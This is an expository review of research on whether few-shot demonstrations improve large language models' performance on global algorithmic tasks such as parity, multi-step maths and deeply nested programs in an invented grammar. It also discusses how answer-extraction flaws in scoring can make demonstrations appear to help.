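# Few-shot demonstrations and global algorithmic reasoning in large language models

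## What demonstrations are, and what makes a task global

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The text that a user gives the model is the prompt. It contains the question the model has to answer, called the query, and sometimes an instruction or solved examples of the same kind of question. Researchers call these solved examples demonstrations, exemplars or shots. Zero-shot prompting uses none, and few-shot prompting uses a small number, usually one to ten.

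A zero-shot prompt can be as short as this:

```
Is the number of ones even?
1011 →
```

The few-shot form of the same prompt adds two solved strings:

```
Is the number of ones even?
1001 → yes
0111 → no
1011 →
```

The right answer is "no" with or without the demonstrations, because 1011 contains three ones. Without them, a model might write "odd", "False", or a sentence about binary numbers, and a scoring program that looks for "yes" or "no" would reject all of these. The two solved strings show that the answer should be "yes" or "no", but not how to work out which.

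In-context learning is a model's adaptation to a task using the text of its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Despite the name, this definition doesn't require the model to learn anything new. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps this broad sense, but notes that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn something new.

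A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For 1011, it could go through the digits and note whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, writing "odd, odd, even, odd" and then answering "no". Demonstrations can contain such steps too. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought unprompted because its developers trained it to, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), OpenAI's o1 made the phrase "reasoning model" widely known, and DeepSeek then showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning can elicit behaviors such as a model checking its own work. Reasoning models write out steps even when tested zero-shot, so older and newer zero-shot scores measure rather different things.

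### Four things a demonstration can supply

Imagine a small language for steering a robot, in which the word for "repeat" is `v_takv`. (The token comes from Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, who test models on programming languages with opaque vocabularies.) One demonstration pairs an instruction with its translation:

```
Repeat 3 times: turn left. → v_takv 3 [ turn left ]
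```

This line shows the answer format, which is bare code without commentary. It also shows the kind of input to expect, which is short English commands containing counts. Finally, it conveys local rules, which a model can apply using only a small part of the input. `v_takv` replaces "repeat", and square brackets enclose whatever the robot repeats.

A demonstration can also supply a whole procedure, and this one does not. The gap becomes visible once blocks stand inside other blocks:

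```
v_takv 2 [ v_takv 3 [ turn left ] move 1 ]
v_takv 2 [ v_takv 3 [ turn left move 1 ] ]
```

Both programs are grammatical and differ only in the position of one bracket, but the robot moves twice under the upper program and six times under the lower one. To place the bracket correctly, a writer must know which blocks are still open and which of them the next command belongs to. A program nested ten deep has ten blocks open at its deepest point. A demonstration with a single block shows the model the new word, but the model must work out on its own how to keep track of the open blocks.

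The model may already have the skill from ordinary programming languages and lack only the new word. The demonstration could then raise its score a good deal without teaching it anything about nesting, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy alone what the demonstration supplied.

The closest match to this division in the literature is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes the format of the examples, the set of possible labels, the distribution of the input texts, and the pairing of each input with its correct label. The format and label set together roughly make up the answer format as defined here. The pairing covers both local rules and whole procedures, because the paper's experiments did not require separating the two.

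In their central test, they gave 12 models 16 demonstrations each, on up to 26 datasets, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in all but one of the set-ups, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points for models that generate the label directly. On these tasks, then, demonstrations helped mainly by showing what inputs and answers look like.

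It is unclear how far that carries over to global procedures. Min and colleagues tested only natural-language classification and multiple-choice tasks, where a model can have learned what a favourable review is before it is given any demonstrations, and they caution that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels. Some models also do use the pairing of inputs with labels. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes later experiments with reversed labels, in which sufficiently large models followed the reversed labels while small ones kept to their prior knowledge. A model given only examples could learn what `v_takv` means only from the pairing.

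### What "global" means

Parity, the question in the prompt above, is the standard example of a task where no part of the input is useful on its own. Changing any one bit of the string changes the answer, so someone who has read only 99 bits of a random 100-bit string can do no better than guess.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, express this with a measure called average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function f and a string x of n bits, let s(x, f) be the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2ⁿ strings of that length. Three functions show the range:

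| Function | Average sensitivity at length n |
|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones even? | n |
| Majority: are more than half of the bits ones? | grows with the square root of n |
| First bit: is the first bit a one? | 1 |

Tasks depend on the whole input to different degrees. In the majority task, for example, every bit counts towards the answer, but flipping one bit changes it only when the numbers of zeros and ones are nearly equal. Someone who samples part of the string can therefore usually guess the answer.

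Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs only with weights so brittle that tiny changes make it compute a different function. They argue that training therefore has trouble finding such weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no transformer with a single layer computes parity and constructs one with four layers that does. Four layers is very few by current standards, so the practical difficulty seems to lie in learning parity rather than in representing it.

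*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a different measure, the "globality degree". It is the smallest number of tokens that one must inspect, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs, to predict the answer noticeably better than chance. For the parity of k chosen bits out of n, with k at most half of n, the degree is k. For the parity of the entire string, however, the token counts already determine the answer, because they include the number of ones. This task is therefore hardly global by this definition, even though it has the highest possible average sensitivity.

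Both measures were made for networks that researchers train on one task, not for a finished model that reads a prompt. In work on prompting, "global" has no agreed formal definition. Li and colleagues, for instance, write that models lose "global state-tracking" in deeply nested programs, but don't say what would make state tracking global or local. State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation as each step changes it. Here, a global procedure is, informally, one whose result depends on the whole input and on steps already taken. Examples include computing parity digit by digit and closing nested blocks, but not replacing one word with another.

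Abbe and colleagues show that if a network writes down the running parity after each digit, the globality degree falls to 2, because each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one further digit. Similarly, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that a chain of thought greatly reduces the brittleness that makes parity hard to learn. Although each step becomes local, the procedure as a whole stays global, since an error at the fifth digit makes every later entry wrong unless a second error cancels it.

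### From GPT-3 to "Let's think step by step"

Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as fit into its input, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Demonstrations about other trivia cannot contain the missing fact, so they most likely helped by showing what kind of question to expect and what kind of answer would count. Brown and colleagues noted that zero-shot prompts are sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form of answer the instruction calls for.

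Demonstrations that showed only answers helped much less with problems that took several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the demonstrations but not the model. In one demonstration, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gave only the answer, 11, while the new version first worked out that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary demonstration, but after the new one it wrote out the steps and correctly answered 9.

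Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content and order of the steps mattered. When the demonstrations led the model to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or to write its reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed near the level of answer-only prompting. Extra text alone was therefore not enough to raise accuracy much, and the model had to write useful steps before giving its answer.

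Every prompt in that work contained demonstrations, so it could not separate the effect of steps from the effect of examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave no examples and began the model's reply with the words "Let's think step by step". The table shows the accuracies they reported for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

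| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No demonstrations, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Reasoning steps account for most of the improvement, but careful demonstrations still add 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K over the one-sentence prompt. With two answer-only demonstrations, accuracy was 33.7% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, practically the same as with eight.

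A smaller experiment in the same work suggests that part of the benefit comes from showing the answer format. Kojima and colleagues put worked demonstrations from a multiple-choice commonsense test in front of multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with algebra demonstrations. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same commonsense demonstrations reached only 27.0%, far below the 78.7% with the bare sentence.

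### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To isolate the effect of demonstrations, an experimenter has to keep the query the same, including the wording of any instruction around it. When Kojima and colleagues shortened their instruction from "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think", accuracy on MultiArith dropped from 78.7% to 57.5%. The sampling settings have to stay the same too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, reports that its model scored 50.5% on a programming benchmark with one demonstration and 60.4% with none, while a competing model, Nemotron-3-Super, scored 50.4% with one and 34.7% with none. But the one-shot runs always took the most probable token and the zero-shot runs sampled at random, so neither difference measures the effect of the demonstration alone.

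Answer extraction, the step that turns a model's free text into something a program can score, can by itself make demonstrations appear to improve reasoning. Demonstrations that all end in "The answer is" teach the model to end that way too, whereas a zero-shot reply needs some other extraction method. Kojima and colleagues encountered this problem on a parity task in which a coin starts heads up, four people in turn flip it or leave it, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Their zero-shot score was 12.8% with one closing phrase for extracting the answer and 53.8% with another. Guessing between "yes" and "no" should give about 50%, so the lower score reflects unusable answers rather than bad tracking of the coin. Comparing that score with a few-shot score would have made demonstrations seem to teach parity when they had only taught the model to say "yes" or "no".

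It also matters whether the demonstrations show reasoning steps or only answers, and whether the zero-shot prompt allows them. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests in twelve Southeast Asian languages, gives models no demonstrations but instructs them to reason step by step in mathematics and science. Comparing that prompt with answer-only demonstrations would add examples and remove the steps at the same time, so a lower few-shot score could come entirely from the missing steps.

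The size of the demonstrations relative to the query also matters. Wei and colleagues gave their models demonstrations of the coin puzzle and then tested them on puzzles with more people than any demonstration had. With answer-only demonstrations, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, solved puzzles of the demonstrated length but failed on longer ones. Demonstrations with steps improved accuracy on the longer puzzles, but not to the level it had reached on the shorter ones. An experimenter who had tested only the demonstrated length would have concluded that answers alone were enough for parity. An experimenter can just as easily make the opposite mistake with nested programs. If every demonstration is one block deep and the query is ten deep, the model may fail because it cannot carry out the procedure, or only because it was never shown the procedure at that depth.

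## Worked solutions to maths word problems

text-davinci-002 scored higher on GSM8K with worked demonstrations than with only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Newer models mostly show no such gain, and where one still appeared, Cheng, Pan and colleagues traced much of it to a flaw in the scoring program (*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2025).

The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. The models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The problems came from GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and from MATH, which has 5,000 problems from high-school competitions. The standard few-shot prompt contained eight demonstrations with written-out steps, and the prompt it was compared with differed only in leaving them out.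 Both prompts told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame.

### A scorer that read the wrong number

OpenCompass, the open-source testing software they used, marks GSM8K by taking the last number in the output. Suppose a problem asks how many bags a baker needs for 30 rolls, at five rolls to a bag. A model without demonstrations might write this (the output is invented):

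```
30 / 5 = 6. The baker needs \boxed{6} bags, with 5 rolls in each.
```

The scorer finds the last number, 5, compares it with the reference answer, 6, and marks the solution wrong. The box makes no difference to it. A model that has just read eight solutions ending in "So the answer is" will probably end the same way:

```
30 / 5 = 6. So the answer is \boxed{6}.
```

Now the last number is 6, so the same arithmetic is marked correct. Cheng and colleagues report a real case in which the model boxed 6 but the scoring program extracted 12. When they changed the program to extract the boxed number, the zero-shot deficit disappeared. The table gives their GSM8K accuracies for the instruction-tuned and base (not instruction-tuned) versions of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

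| Qwen2.5-72B | Eight demonstrations | Zero-shot, old scorer | Zero-shot, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 95.75% | 91.58% | 95.83% |
| Base | 90.52% | 84.69% | 90.27% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the flaw had hidden 56 correct answers. After the correction, the two prompts' scores differ by one problem out of 1,319.

An artefact of this kind can be far larger. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, took demonstrations from GSM8K's own training data, where four hash signs precede each final answer. They scored every output twice. One method searched for the hash signs, and the other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

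| Demonstrations | Accuracy, hash-sign search | Accuracy, restated answer | Outputs the search could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% | 16.1% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% | 4.6% |

Both accuracy columns score the same solutions, so the improvement in the hash-sign column reflects the model learning to write hash signs rather than learning arithmetic from the examples. An instruction about the answer format produced most of this gain without further demonstrations, raising the one-demonstration score under the hash-sign search from 3.0% to 83.3%. With no demonstrations, the model scored 88.6%, higher than any score in the table.

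### What the worked steps contribute

To find out which parts of a demonstration matter, Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of it with "xxx". They masked the question first, then also the worked solution, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the zero-shot level. The closing phrase improved accuracy even when everything else was masked. However, they used the old scorer, so the experiment mainly shows which parts convey the answer format. It can't rule out that the worked solution also helps with reasoning.

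Their later tests used the corrected scorer, so they address that question more directly. These tests covered seven ways of choosing demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the query, and a preference for solutions with many steps. In most cases, eight demonstrations did no better than none. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, and on MATH nearly every few-shot prompt scored below the zero-shot prompt.

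Ordinary demonstrations may be too easy for strong models, so Cheng and colleagues tried solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model, and from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These generally beat the ordinary eight demonstrations but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max.

Cheng and colleagues also damaged the demonstrations by replacing half of the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most settings, and they conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations.

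One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the problems were the same. The demonstrations corrected 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones. Random sampling cannot explain the difference, since the model always took the most probable token. Any change of wording might shift the errors in this way, but a model that ignored its demonstrations would have made the same errors both times. The evidence better supports the claim that demonstrations gave no net benefit than the claim that they had no influence.

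Demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% zero-shot but at most 74.2% with GSM8K's human-written solutions as demonstrations, however they extracted the answer. With correct solutions that Mathstral itself had written, it scored between 81.6% and 83.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from the style of the human solutions rather than the presence of examples.

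Demonstrations probably helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly by getting it to reason before it answered. The model scored 67.3% when given only the problem and 80.2% with four human-written demonstrations. But it sometimes stated an answer before reasoning, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 81.4% without any demonstrations.

### Models that still gain, and how far the result reaches

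Under the corrected scorer, eight demonstrations still considerably improved the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B and the small Llama-3.2-1B, so answer extraction cannot explain these gains. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations supply intermediate steps that these models struggle to produce alone. A simpler possibility is that weak models do not reliably follow the instruction to reason, and that examples get them to do so. Size alone does not determine whether a model benefits, because the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best with no demonstrations.

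Base models are another exception. On MATH, demonstrations raised the Qwen2.5-72B base model's score from 70.60% to 75.82%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 81.64% without them and 81.30% with them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the quality and length of demonstrations still substantially affect base models' maths scores, and that longer worked solutions generally help. For harder problems, Yandex's testers leave demonstrations out because examples can limit how long a model reasons. A demonstration therefore shows a model how long to reason as well as what format to use, and that length may be too short for the problem.

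Frontier models have almost no room left to improve on such problems. The five proprietary models that Han and colleagues tested zero-shot scored between 96.4% and 99.2% on grade-school maths in English.

Word problems also require little use of global procedures. A GSM8K problem typically takes three or four simple steps, using arithmetic that the model has seen many times in training. It doesn't require anything like keeping track of ten open blocks. These experiments show that demonstrations supply format to strong models, but they can't show whether demonstrations could teach a long procedure that a model lacks.

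### Corrupted demonstrations in 2022

The suspicion that demonstrations teach less than they seem to predates these models. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little damage to performance, but their demonstrations contained no reasoning steps. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered the reasoning steps, mainly using a smaller, 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

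On GSM8K, this model scored 10.11% with answer-only demonstrations and 27.37% with worked solutions. Accuracy was still 25.70% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in the demonstrations, so that a child started with α toys and received β more from each parent. It was 28.20% with unrealistic quantities such as 5.5 toys. Deleting the numbers eliminated the gain. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also altered what they call patterns, such as the equations in a solution, and concluded that it is "practically immaterial" whether these are factually correct, although the demonstrations must contain some pattern. This fits the idea that demonstrations select a skill the model already has.

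The content of the demonstrations did matter in their sorting task, because it determined which task the model was doing. Worked demonstrations raised accuracy from 46.0% to 60.6%, and demonstrations with larger numbers raised it to 80.0%. In the ordinary example they print, the list contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, so sorting it gives the same answer as counting to nine. Larger numbers such as 11, 23 and 34 make it clear that the task is to sort. Wrong steps might matter even more when the steps are themselves the procedure, as in long addition.

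### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out steps without needing an example, and demonstrations may even make it perform worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) states that few-shot prompting of the model "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly. The paper gives no scores for this claim and does not specify whether the demonstrations contained reasoning. If they gave only answers, the missing steps alone could explain the drop.

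"Consistently" is too strong, because in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% zero-shot to 91.29% with 30 demonstrations. The boundaries between levels are partly a convention of the dataset, which examples can show. The gain therefore seems to involve labels and local rules rather than a long procedure.

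In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether demonstrations with full reasoning would remove the harm. They gave five smaller reasoning models complete solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems resembling the query. Two of the five had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Missing reasoning cannot explain these losses, but length might contribute, since each solution makes the prompt much longer.

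Wang and colleagues blame two failures. A model may treat the query as the same problem as the demonstration and copy its steps, or it may fail to adapt a useful method. One of their queries concerns a row of chairs in which no three consecutive chairs may all be occupied. The demonstration listed forbidden pairs of neighbours, and the model wrongly forbade any two adjacent occupied chairs.

The paper's example of copying is less convincing. The query asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took from the demonstration the idea that two groups of digits each sum to 18. The paper treats this as a mistake, but it is correct, because divisibility by 11 forces the digits in odd positions to sum to 18 and those in even positions to do the same.

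One remedy was to have models first compare the demonstration problem with the query, then extract a general method, and finally solve the query without seeing the demonstration. This raised the score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME 2025. The demonstrations evidently contained something useful that models failed to extract in a single pass, although the extra passes also gave the model more chances to work on the problem.

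### Football with altered rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task that is easier than most word problems. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and decides who won. In some versions a team scores by missing, or the lowest score wins. The prompt states the rules and asks for reasoning before the answer. Across 14 models and seven sets of rules, average accuracy fell from 94.6% zero-shot to 81.8% with three demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 made no zero-shot errors in 700 questions, but with demonstrations its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules.

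This comparison used different queries in the zero-shot and few-shot conditions. Albright and colleagues took both the demonstrations and the few-shot queries from the harder half of the questions, those that the fewest models had solved. Even if that half contained all of every model's zero-shot errors, the selection would only double the average error rate, from 5.4% to 10.8%. The actual few-shot rate was 18.2%, so the selection cannot account for the whole drop in accuracy. It cannot explain any of DeepSeek-R1's losses, because that model made no zero-shot errors.

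Answer-only demonstrations are a plausible cause. Albright and colleagues describe the demonstrations as correct question-answer pairs but print none, so it is unclear whether the answers included any counting. If they didn't, the model saw three requests for reasoning, each followed by only an answer. Format may also have contributed. Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 48% to 7% when misses earned the points. With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33%, so 7% suggests that many replies were unusable or followed the normal rules of football.

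A few scores rose with demonstrations. GPT-4.1-mini got 100% zero-shot on six of the rule sets but only 78% when the lowest score won, and demonstrations raised the 78% to 98%. This fits the idea that examples can clear up a misunderstood local rule.

### Chains of rules and arithmetic

The problems in *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) come closer to a global procedure. A program generates facts about invented entities and rules for deriving new numbers from old ones. To find the requested value, a model must pick out the relevant rules and apply them in order, so an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. "Shallow" problems need chains of one to three steps, and "deep" ones need four to six. The numbers in the rules range either from 1 to 10 or from −100 to 100.

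With three demonstrations, average accuracy rose for 14 of the 29 models and fell for 15. DeepSeek-R1 stayed practically the same, at 95.60% without demonstrations and 95.65% with them. Some individual changes were large and erratic, as these accuracies for Qwen3-8B show:

| Problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, small numbers | 90.8% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
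| Shallow, large numbers | 60.8% | 56.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 62.0% | 81.6% |
| Deep, small numbers | 31.4% | 5.8% | 13.6% | 23.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Deep, large numbers | 11.4% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

Two demonstrations added 20 points on shallow problems with large numbers, but most of that gain disappeared with four. This looks more like sensitivity to the particular prompt, since a model that had learned a procedure from two examples should not get much worse with four.

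Format is a less obvious explanation here than on GSM8K, because the zero-shot prompt already described the required layout and included a sample. But the sample was faulty, since its last step arrived at 15 and the line below gave the answer as 37. Demonstrations may have cleared up some of that confusion.

Demonstrations affected how some models presented their work. Liu and colleagues also scored the intermediate steps in the summary each model had to write. For Qwen3-1.7B, three demonstrations raised this score from 5.16% to 14.06%, while its answer accuracy rose only from 50.45% to 52.75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from laying out the steps in a form the scorer could credit.

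Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to demonstrations that divert the model's attention, but the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggest a more specific cause. With three demonstrations, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 24.0% on shallow problems with large numbers but only from 59.4% to 58.0% on deep problems with small numbers, so the length of the chain was evidently not the problem. The generator's own solutions are terse, with one line for each rule applied. If the demonstrations took that form, a model that copied it would do each calculation in a single line, which is easy with numbers up to 10 and error-prone with numbers up to 100. Qwen3-8B had the reverse pattern, losing most on deep chains, so terse arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

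## Writing programs in an unfamiliar nested language

The word `v_takv` comes from RoboGrid, a benchmark that Li and colleagues designed to test the deep nesting that word problems lack. Each prompt contains the rules of a small programming language that the model has never seen. The model writes programs in this language for a robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up objects.

### From instructions to code

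The rules form a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that can nest a structure inside another of the same kind to any depth. The simplified example below uses opaque words from one of the paper's vocabularies, but keeps the robot's commands in English for readability.

```
program:    stmt+
stmt:       action | loop | if
action:     "v_qnuc" command "v_ojrp"
loop:       "v_takv" NUMBER "v_gqge" "[" stmt+ "]"
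if:         "v_abgh" condition "v_xhfm" "[" stmt+ "]"
```

The plus sign means "one or more" and the vertical bar means "or". A loop contains statements, and a statement can itself be a loop, so the grammar allows nesting without limit. In the hardest of the three RoboGrid tasks, the model receives an instruction like this one:

```
Repeat 2 times: [ Repeat 3 times: [ Turn left. ] Move forward 1 steps. ]
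```

The correct translation is:

```
v_takv 2 v_gqge [
    v_takv 3 v_gqge [ v_qnuc turn left v_ojrp ]
    v_qnuc go forward 1 v_ojrp
]
```

The real grammars add else-branches, arithmetic in place of plain counts, and conditions such as holding a key but not a box. A program generates the opaque vocabularies at random, so a model can't guess from experience that `v_takv` starts a loop.

The sample instruction that Li and colleagues print also has brackets around its blocks. A translator could work through such a text from left to right, one phrase at a time, copying each bracket without working out which blocks are open. Most of the translation rules are therefore local. The global part is keeping track of one's position in a long text, since a translator who loses their place will drop a bracket or write a block twice. Both errors appear in the paper's case studies.

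Three scores measure the result:

- **Parses:** the grammar allows the program.
- **Right end state:** the program also leaves the robot in the same position, facing the same way and holding the same objects, as the reference program does.
- **Right structure:** the program's syntax tree, which records what stands inside what, is identical to that of the reference program.

Each score is at most as high as the one before, because the robot can't run a program that doesn't parse, and two programs with identical trees always do the same thing. A program can still reach the right end state with a different tree. One of the paper's reference programs repeats a turn `((4 * 4) + 3)` times, and a model wrote 19 instead. The robot ends up in the same state, but the answer fails on structure even though its nesting is correct. The end-state score can also be too generous. A depth-10 program in the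 paper contains a loop that runs zero times, so mistakes in the commands inside it can't change where the robot finishes.

### Results at depth 10

Li and colleagues gave each of ten models 200 instructions with a nesting limit of ten and opaque vocabularies. The prompts included no demonstrations and asked the models to reason step by step. The last column shows results from an easier task, in which the model receives only a target state and may write any program that reaches it.

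| Model | Parses | Right end state | Right structure | Parses, target-state task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 39.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 60.5% | 6.0% | 100% |
| GLM4.7 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0% | 34.5% | 19.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 95.5% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 21.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 76.5% |
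| MiniMax M2.1 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Reading the grammar and using its unfamiliar words were evidently not the main obstacle for most of these models. In the target-state task, they could avoid nesting. To move the robot from (0, 0) to (0, 46) and leave it facing west, for example, a program needs only one long move and one turn. MiniMax M2.1 wrote valid code for 91.5% of the target states but only 8.5% of the nested instructions.

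GPT-5-mini wrote 121 programs that reached the right end state but only 12 with the right structure. Simplified arithmetic is a plausible cause, since Li and colleagues describe it as a common failure, but they don't count how often each model did it. The structure score therefore may not reliably measure how well a model tracks nesting.

### What depth does

In their further experiments, Li and colleagues used one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and varied the nesting limit from 2 to 20.

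| Nesting limit | Parses | Right structure | Right structure among programs that parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.0% | 93% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 9.0% | 42% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

At depth 2, nearly every program that parsed also had the right structure, so almost all failures were grammar violations. At depth 20, even the programs that parsed nearly always had the wrong structure. Li and colleagues attribute this to a loss of global state tracking.

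Length could account for part of the decline. The generator builds a program by repeatedly choosing an action, a loop or a conditional, and it stops nesting only at the depth limit. Raising the limit therefore makes programs longer on average as well as deeper, and a longer program has more chances for error. The test of else-branches has the same problem, because an else-branch also adds text. When every conditional had one, only 13.0% of programs parsed, and when none did, the share with the right structure rose from 9.0% to 15.0%. A cleaner test would compare deep programs with flat ones of equal length.

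The vocabulary made less difference than the paper suggests. With ordinary keywords such as "repeat", 24.5% of the depth-10 programs parsed, compared with 21.5% for the opaque words. That difference is six programs out of 200, which could easily be due to chance, yet Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on the meanings of familiar keywords.

Chain of thought had a far larger effect. At depth 2, 9.5% of programs parsed when the model answered directly, and 42.0% when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, almost no programs had the right structure by depth 5. Writing out steps lets the model record its place, but that record was evidently still unreliable at depth 20.

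### Adding demonstrations

Li and colleagues then added solved examples at depth 10, keeping the chain of thought. With no examples, 21.5% of the programs parsed and 9.0% had the right structure. With one example, the figures were 20.0% and 6.0%. The share that parsed was 20.5% with two examples and 21.0% with five. They conclude that examples provide no clear advantage for deeply recursive structures and may add distracting noise.

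If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent samples, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.215 and n = 200, this is about 3 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, because both scores are uncertain.

Five demonstrations changed the parse rate by −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −8.5 to +7.5. This rules out a gain near the 32 points that chain of thought gave at depth 2, but not a modest one. The drop in correct structure after one demonstration, from 18 programs to 12, has an interval from about −8 to +2 points, so it doesn't show that the demonstration did any harm. If every condition used the same 200 instructions, comparing results instruction by instruction could narrow these intervals, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

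The experiment's design further limits the conclusion. It covers one model at one depth, and the prompt already contained the complete grammar, so the demonstrations could illustrate the rules but not supply a missing one. The paper does not state how deep the demonstrations were, whether they included reasoning, or whether they used the same vocabulary as the query. The generator can draw a new vocabulary for each problem, and demonstrations with different opaque words would be a poor guide to the ones the model needed.

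Li and colleagues found that demonstrations fail with deep programs. They suggest that examples "might assist with surface-level alignment in simpler tasks", but they report no few-shot scores for shallow programs, so the experiment does not show that demonstrations help with those.

Yet demonstrations seem most likely to help with shallow programs. More than half of MiMo-V2-Flash's programs at depth 2 broke the grammar, and several of the syntax errors in the paper's case studies concern local rules. In one, a model wrote `DO`, the grammar's name for a token, instead of the token itself. In another, it wrote "3 times 2" where the language required `3 * 2`. A single solved line would show the correct form in both cases. The paper doesn't report how common such errors were at depth 10. If they were common there too, the flat parse rate would be evidence that demonstrations do not fix even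 local rules once the grammar is in the prompt.

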